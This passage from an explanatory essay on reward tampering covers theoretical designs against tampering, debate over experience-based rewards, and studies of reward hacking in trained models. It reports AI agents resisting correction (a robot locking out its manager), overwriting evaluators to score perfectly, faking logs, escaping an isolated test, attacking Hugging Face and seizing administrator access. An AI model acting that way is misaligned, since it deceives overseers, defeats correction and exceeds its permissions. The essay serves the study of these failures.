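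*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

which scores every future state with the program installed now.

In the office with ten messes and a run of ten minutes, the robot can clean one mess a minute for a total reward of −45. Or it can spend the first minute rewriting the program to give 100 a minute whatever the camera shows, and then stand still. A standard robot expects −10 and then nine rewards of 100 from this second plan, a total of 890, so it rewrites the program. A current-RF robot scores the same plan with its present program. The office would still contain ten messes after every minute, so the plan scores −100, and the robot cleans because cleaning scores −45.

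This protection can also make the robot resist correction. Suppose six of the ten items on the floor are rubbish and four are drawings, the present program counts them all as messes, and the run lasts 20 minutes. The robot clears the rubbish first. After six minutes the manager will arrive and correct the program, after which the robot will leave the drawings alone. The present program scores this as a loss of 4 points a minute for the remaining 14 minutes. Locking the door would keep the manager out, but it takes a minute.

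| Plan | Score if the robot foresees how correction will change its behaviour | Score if it plans as though nothing will change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and leave the door open | −95 | −45 |
| Lock the door, then clean | −55 | −55 |

A robot that foresees the change locks the door so the manager can't correct its program. A robot that doesn't consider the change plans as if it will keep clearing drawings to the end, so it treats locking the door as a waste of a minute. It leaves the door open, the manager corrects the program, and the robot stops picking up drawings. Everitt and colleagues call the first design TI-considering and the second TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the change in the robot's aim when its program changes.

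In their own example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and a visit to the user corrects it. They work out that an optimal standard agent would edit the program to reward both and would collect both. A TI-considering agent would avoid the user and gather rocks, while a TI-ignoring agent would gather diamonds as intended. These are deductions about ideal agents, not results from training.

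An agent that ignores future changes to its program won't protect it from accidental ones either. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the choice between ignoring and considering such changes depend on whether protection or correctability matters more. Designers may also make this choice partly without noticing, through the training method they use. Everitt and colleagues report earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best actions will follow it, may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering ones.

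The results for both designs assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if tenants read the program before letting the robot in, and the robot might then edit it to win their trust. Both results also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which program is installed later. The result for the TI-considering design further assumes that the program reveals nothing else useful about the world. Otherwise, the robot might change the program just to learn from the manager's reaction.

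Everitt and colleagues trace the basic idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Hibbard summarises Schmidhuber as concluding that such programs would not choose changes incompatible with their present utility function. Both also cite Dewey's 2011 paper, but Everitt and colleagues do not cite his 2014 paper. Amodei and colleagues cite both papers. The formal work on tampering therefore draws more on the 2011 paper, and the 2014 paper's clearest influence here is the name that Christiano took from it.

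### Learning the reward without steering it

TI-ignoring agents accept correction but can't prepare for it. The studio robot would keep picking up drawings until the manager arrived, even if it had good reason to expect the change. Everitt and colleagues consider two uninfluenceable designs that can plan ahead.

A direct learner treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, much like Dewey's value learner. It has an incentive to get informative evidence, so it would seek out the manager. But it might also interrogate the manager by force, since that would be informative too. Because the agent never observes the intended reward, it can't learn from data how corrections relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

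The other design rewards the robot according to the program the manager would have installed if the robot had followed some fixed, harmless routine, such as standing by the manager's desk. The robot then gains nothing by bullying the manager into installing a more generous program, because it would not have bullied anyone while standing by the desk. But as with the direct learner, the design does not rule out forceful questioning, since the robot can still gain by finding out what the manager would have installed. The robot may also ignore a real correction that the manager would never have made in that imaginary case. To limit the damage from such errors, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that people can always replace it.

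### When the reward program gets false information

None of this addresses the robot putting tape over the lens, which gives the program misleading input without changing the program itself. If the robot and the program share one camera, the robot has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see. But the office's ceiling camera is used only for scoring, so the robot can cover it and still see.

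One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function exists that gives reward only for acting that way. They admit that this has little practical use, since anyone who could write that function could usually program the behaviour directly. A useful version would have to recognise a clean office however the robot had cleaned it. They note that maximising a history-based reward is what Dewey called observation-utility maximisation in 2011, and it has the same difficulty as *U*.

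Their other remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, computes the reward from what the agent believes about the world. After taping the lens, the robot still believes there are ten messes on the floor, so its reward is still −10. This works only if the reward program reads the robot's beliefs correctly. Retraining could change how the model stores 90% confidence that the floor is clean, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which would reverse the reward. A TI-considering robot might then resist retraining, so the TI-ignoring design is useful here as well.

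The beliefs also have to track the messes. Training a model to predict future observations encourages this only if some future observation could reveal the messes. None could if the tape can never come off and nothing else in the office reveals the dirt.

Everitt and colleagues find that the designs can be combined so that, under their assumptions, neither kind of tampering helps the agent. This would be a strong result for an agent that maximised exactly the quantity they specify. They set aside whether training produces such an agent, a question on which Turner and Cohen disagree. They also leave open the problem that a reward program with correct information can still reward the wrong thing.

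### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, suggest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that users could correct a wrong reward over time. They predict that agents will learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, and so surpass what human data can teach. Rewards would come from measurable consequences such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's heart rate. Silver and Sutton argue that an expert who judges an action in advance limits the agent to strategies the expert already appreciates.

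Silver and Sutton think a single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user. Someone who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and their reports of how satisfied they are would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements below it. They argue that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, signs of human concern would change a paperclip-maximising agent's reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They accept that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

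Steve Byrnes replied the same month, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that an agent could exploit such rewards. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam, or, if satisfaction counts, force the user to report satisfaction. He thinks the two levels do not help, because even if the system can choose among a hundred measurements, each is a dangerous reward to maximise.

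Byrnes also doubts that trial and error will keep working. Developers now train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. He expects this to work for quite a while, and to make money. But an agent that plans well enough will see being switched off as an obstacle to its aims, and hide them until nobody can stop it. Some plans, such as copying itself elsewhere or editing its reward function, need to work only once, so correcting the agent afterwards would be too late.

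His claim that every available reward is dangerous goes further than his examples. They show that the obvious candidates have loopholes, and he offers to find one in any reward that somebody writes down, but this offer doesn't prove that every reward has one. His objection to user feedback is harder to answer. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, which would put the user in the position of the office camera. Their plan needs an agent that neither manipulates the feedback nor resists the adjustments, and they don't explain how to build one. The designs of Everitt and colleagues address that gap, at least in theory.

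Silver and Sutton cite neither of Dewey's papers. Byrnes cites the 2011 one as evidence that researchers already knew about such flaws. The dispute has some practical importance because Silver is now pursuing the programme at a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the company's method as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are often kind because they inherit human tendencies from human text, and that an agent trained without that text would not have those tendencies.

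In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for a field of research on how to design reward functions. He points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, though it sounds much better, because a reward function can react only to lies it detects. He estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

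Byrnes's main lead is the human brain, whose built-in rewards seem to produce compassion and respect for norms in most people. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, cites human social instincts as an existence proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents. Byrnes has hypotheses about how those instincts work but says they need much more experimental evidence. He adds that if no reward function could make a very capable AI care about people, that would also be good to know.

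## Evidence from trained AI systems

Everitt and colleagues' results concern ideal agents. Experiments on trained systems can show whether rewards get harder to design well as agents become more capable, and whether agents interfere with the process that produces their reward.

Much of this evidence comes from tests, which usually involve no reward in the strict sense of a signal that changes the agent during training. A test score doesn't change the agent, though the agent may know that someone will compute one. If the office robot taped over its camera in a test after training, it would gain nothing, but its designers would learn something about its training. They might infer that it was aiming for a high score, though other aims could explain the same behaviour.

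### Stronger agents with the same faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the trend most directly. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on these rewards, then scored the agents on the intended outcome. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

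In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the intended outcome. In one of these, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The intended outcome was a short average journey time, but the faulty reward was for a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. With invented numbers, nine cars at 100 km/h and one at a standstill average 90 km/h, but if the tenth car merges and all ten slow to 85 km/h, the average is 85 km/h.

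In four of the five cases the change was abrupt. Above a certain network size, the agent switched to a different strategy and the intended outcome got sharply worse. Designers who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Checking that the reward usually rose and fell with the intended outcome would not have helped much either, because it did so in most of the cases with hacking.

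Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. When the reward for Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth flying, using larger networks did not lower the intended score, but training for longer eventually did.

These experiments test Dewey's trend directly because the reward stays the same while the agent's capability changes. They show that the trend has exceptions, since four of the nine faults did no harm in larger networks. Another version of Riverraid rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, so they also scored more points in the game.

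The count of five also depends on what the experimenters chose as the intended outcome. In the insulin task, larger networks did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. These networks counted as failures because the intended outcome was low cost, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment. Each agent did one task in a simulator, so the experiments provide little evidence about generality or autonomy.

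### Successive frontier models

Language models do many kinds of work, so they are closer to the general agents that Dewey had in mind. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. On another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, it did so in at least 30% of runs. The difference fits the advice of Amodei and colleagues to hide how a reward arises, though METR notes that the second set may also have been harder.

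Some of the hacks were tampering. On one programming problem, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave a perfect score. But o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR thinks, judging from o3's behavior, that similar cheating earned reward in training and that the habit carried over.

o3 did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference either. On one task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, in 70% when told not to reward hack, and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

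A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Undetected cheating also affects plots of hacking against capability, because it makes a model look more capable than it is.

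Comparisons across several models give conflicting results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects three comparisons on coding tasks. One is by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the others come from the benchmarks ImpossibleBench and SpecBench. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds a fourth, on cybersecurity tasks.

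| Comparison | Do more capable models hack more? |
| --- | --- |
| Cursor | Generally yes, except for GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench | Generally yes, except for Claude models |
| SpecBench | No, they hack less |
| AISI | No clear trend |

All five models in AISI's comparison tried to cheat, which AISI defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on the model's capability.

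Some newer models hack less than earlier ones. On coding problems with no honest solution, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview hacked less often than any of the company's earlier models, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests). The rate was 37.5% with no special instruction and 20% when the prompt told the model not to hack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this model is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

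A lower rate could mean that models have become better at hiding their hacks. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But if higher rates support Dewey's principle and lower rates only suggest concealment, no measurement could count against the principle. The impossible coding problems partly avoid this difficulty because any answer that passes their tests must be a hack. Better hiding therefore can't easily explain a lower rate on them, though a model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere.

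None of these comparisons isolates capability as Pan and colleagues did, because developers also change the training tasks, repair known loopholes and add training against cheating between one model and the next. A flat rate of hacking could therefore mean that reward design is no harder than before, or that developers are working harder at it. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 gives some support to the second explanation. OpenAI says it has repaired the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. It also says that having so many tasks makes it difficult to ensure that the model can solve every one in the intended way. This is a developer's explanation of its own failure, but it describes the difficulty that Dewey predicted.

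A bad reward may also do damage beyond the task it was meant for. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic found in November 2025 that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour in a model, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, so that hacking still counted as following instructions. This result supports the claim that reward design matters, because one overlooked loophole may affect all of a model's behaviour. It does not show whether loopholes become harder to avoid as models improve.

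### Whether models aim at what a grader rewards

Frequent hacking is compatible with Turner's view that trained networks usually don't aim at reward. A model might have learned to skip difficult tests, for example, without representing reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more directly whether models aim at reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's work. In one of their examples, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

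A model may distrust such text, so they changed its beliefs by further training. They wrote realistic documents, such as academic papers and news articles, in which graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure is

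*grader gap* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

where *f*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader rewards it and the other authority opposes it, and *f*₂ is how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that merely found the style more noticeable after reading about it would use it equally often in both copies, and the gap would be zero.

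Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where a model had to break a promise to finish its task, the late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed graders reward.

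The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, versus 33 without that training. A second model that Redwood had trained to hack, but that had apparently learned the behavior less strongly, changed much less.

This is better evidence about aims than a count of hacks, and it suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that writes code in the grader's preferred style also has not tampered with anything. The growing gap is only limited evidence about Dewey's trend, because it comes from one training run and the versions differ in how much training they had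 received.

### Agents that tried to find out how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

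METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal solutions. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so METR thinks the answers would have passed.

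The agents were therefore trying to defeat a scorer that existed only in their reasoning. This complicates the advice to hide how a reward arises, because not knowing how the scoring worked seems to have given capable agents a reason to investigate it.

The agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently all small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the logs accurately recorded output that the agents had already faked. METR saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period it investigated.

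Agents also interfered with OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July some gained administrator access to parts of those systems. One agent had been assigned to break into a piece of software. From 9 July, it tried to get that software replaced with a version it controlled, which would have let it complete the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement. This was attempted tampering, because the replacement would have given the scorer false evidence that the agent had broken into the original software. However, the attempt was aimed at a test score, not a reward used to train the agent.

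It is also unclear whether each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would normally avoid. However, the agents that organised these experiments often recruited agents with little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they expected the scorer to reject them anyway.

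OpenAI's investigation links this behaviour to reward in the strict sense. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the positive reward it received reinforced the behaviour. This was hacking without tampering, because the grader's result was correct and the copy did match. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one of them, probing of the surrounding computer systems also increased. METR's investigation did not cover training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own account.

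The incident shows that current agents will attempt tampering and can put great effort into it. It is weaker evidence about the trend, since nobody ran much weaker models under the same conditions. OpenAI's figures suggest that long unsupervised work on badly designed tasks makes the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

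People missed chances to intervene. A monitoring tool had flagged related activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. AISI describes a smaller case with a similar cause, in which it had accidentally made a model's task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

The models' behavior also depended on the test conditions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later preliminary experiments, it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and the models' tendency to compromise surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.
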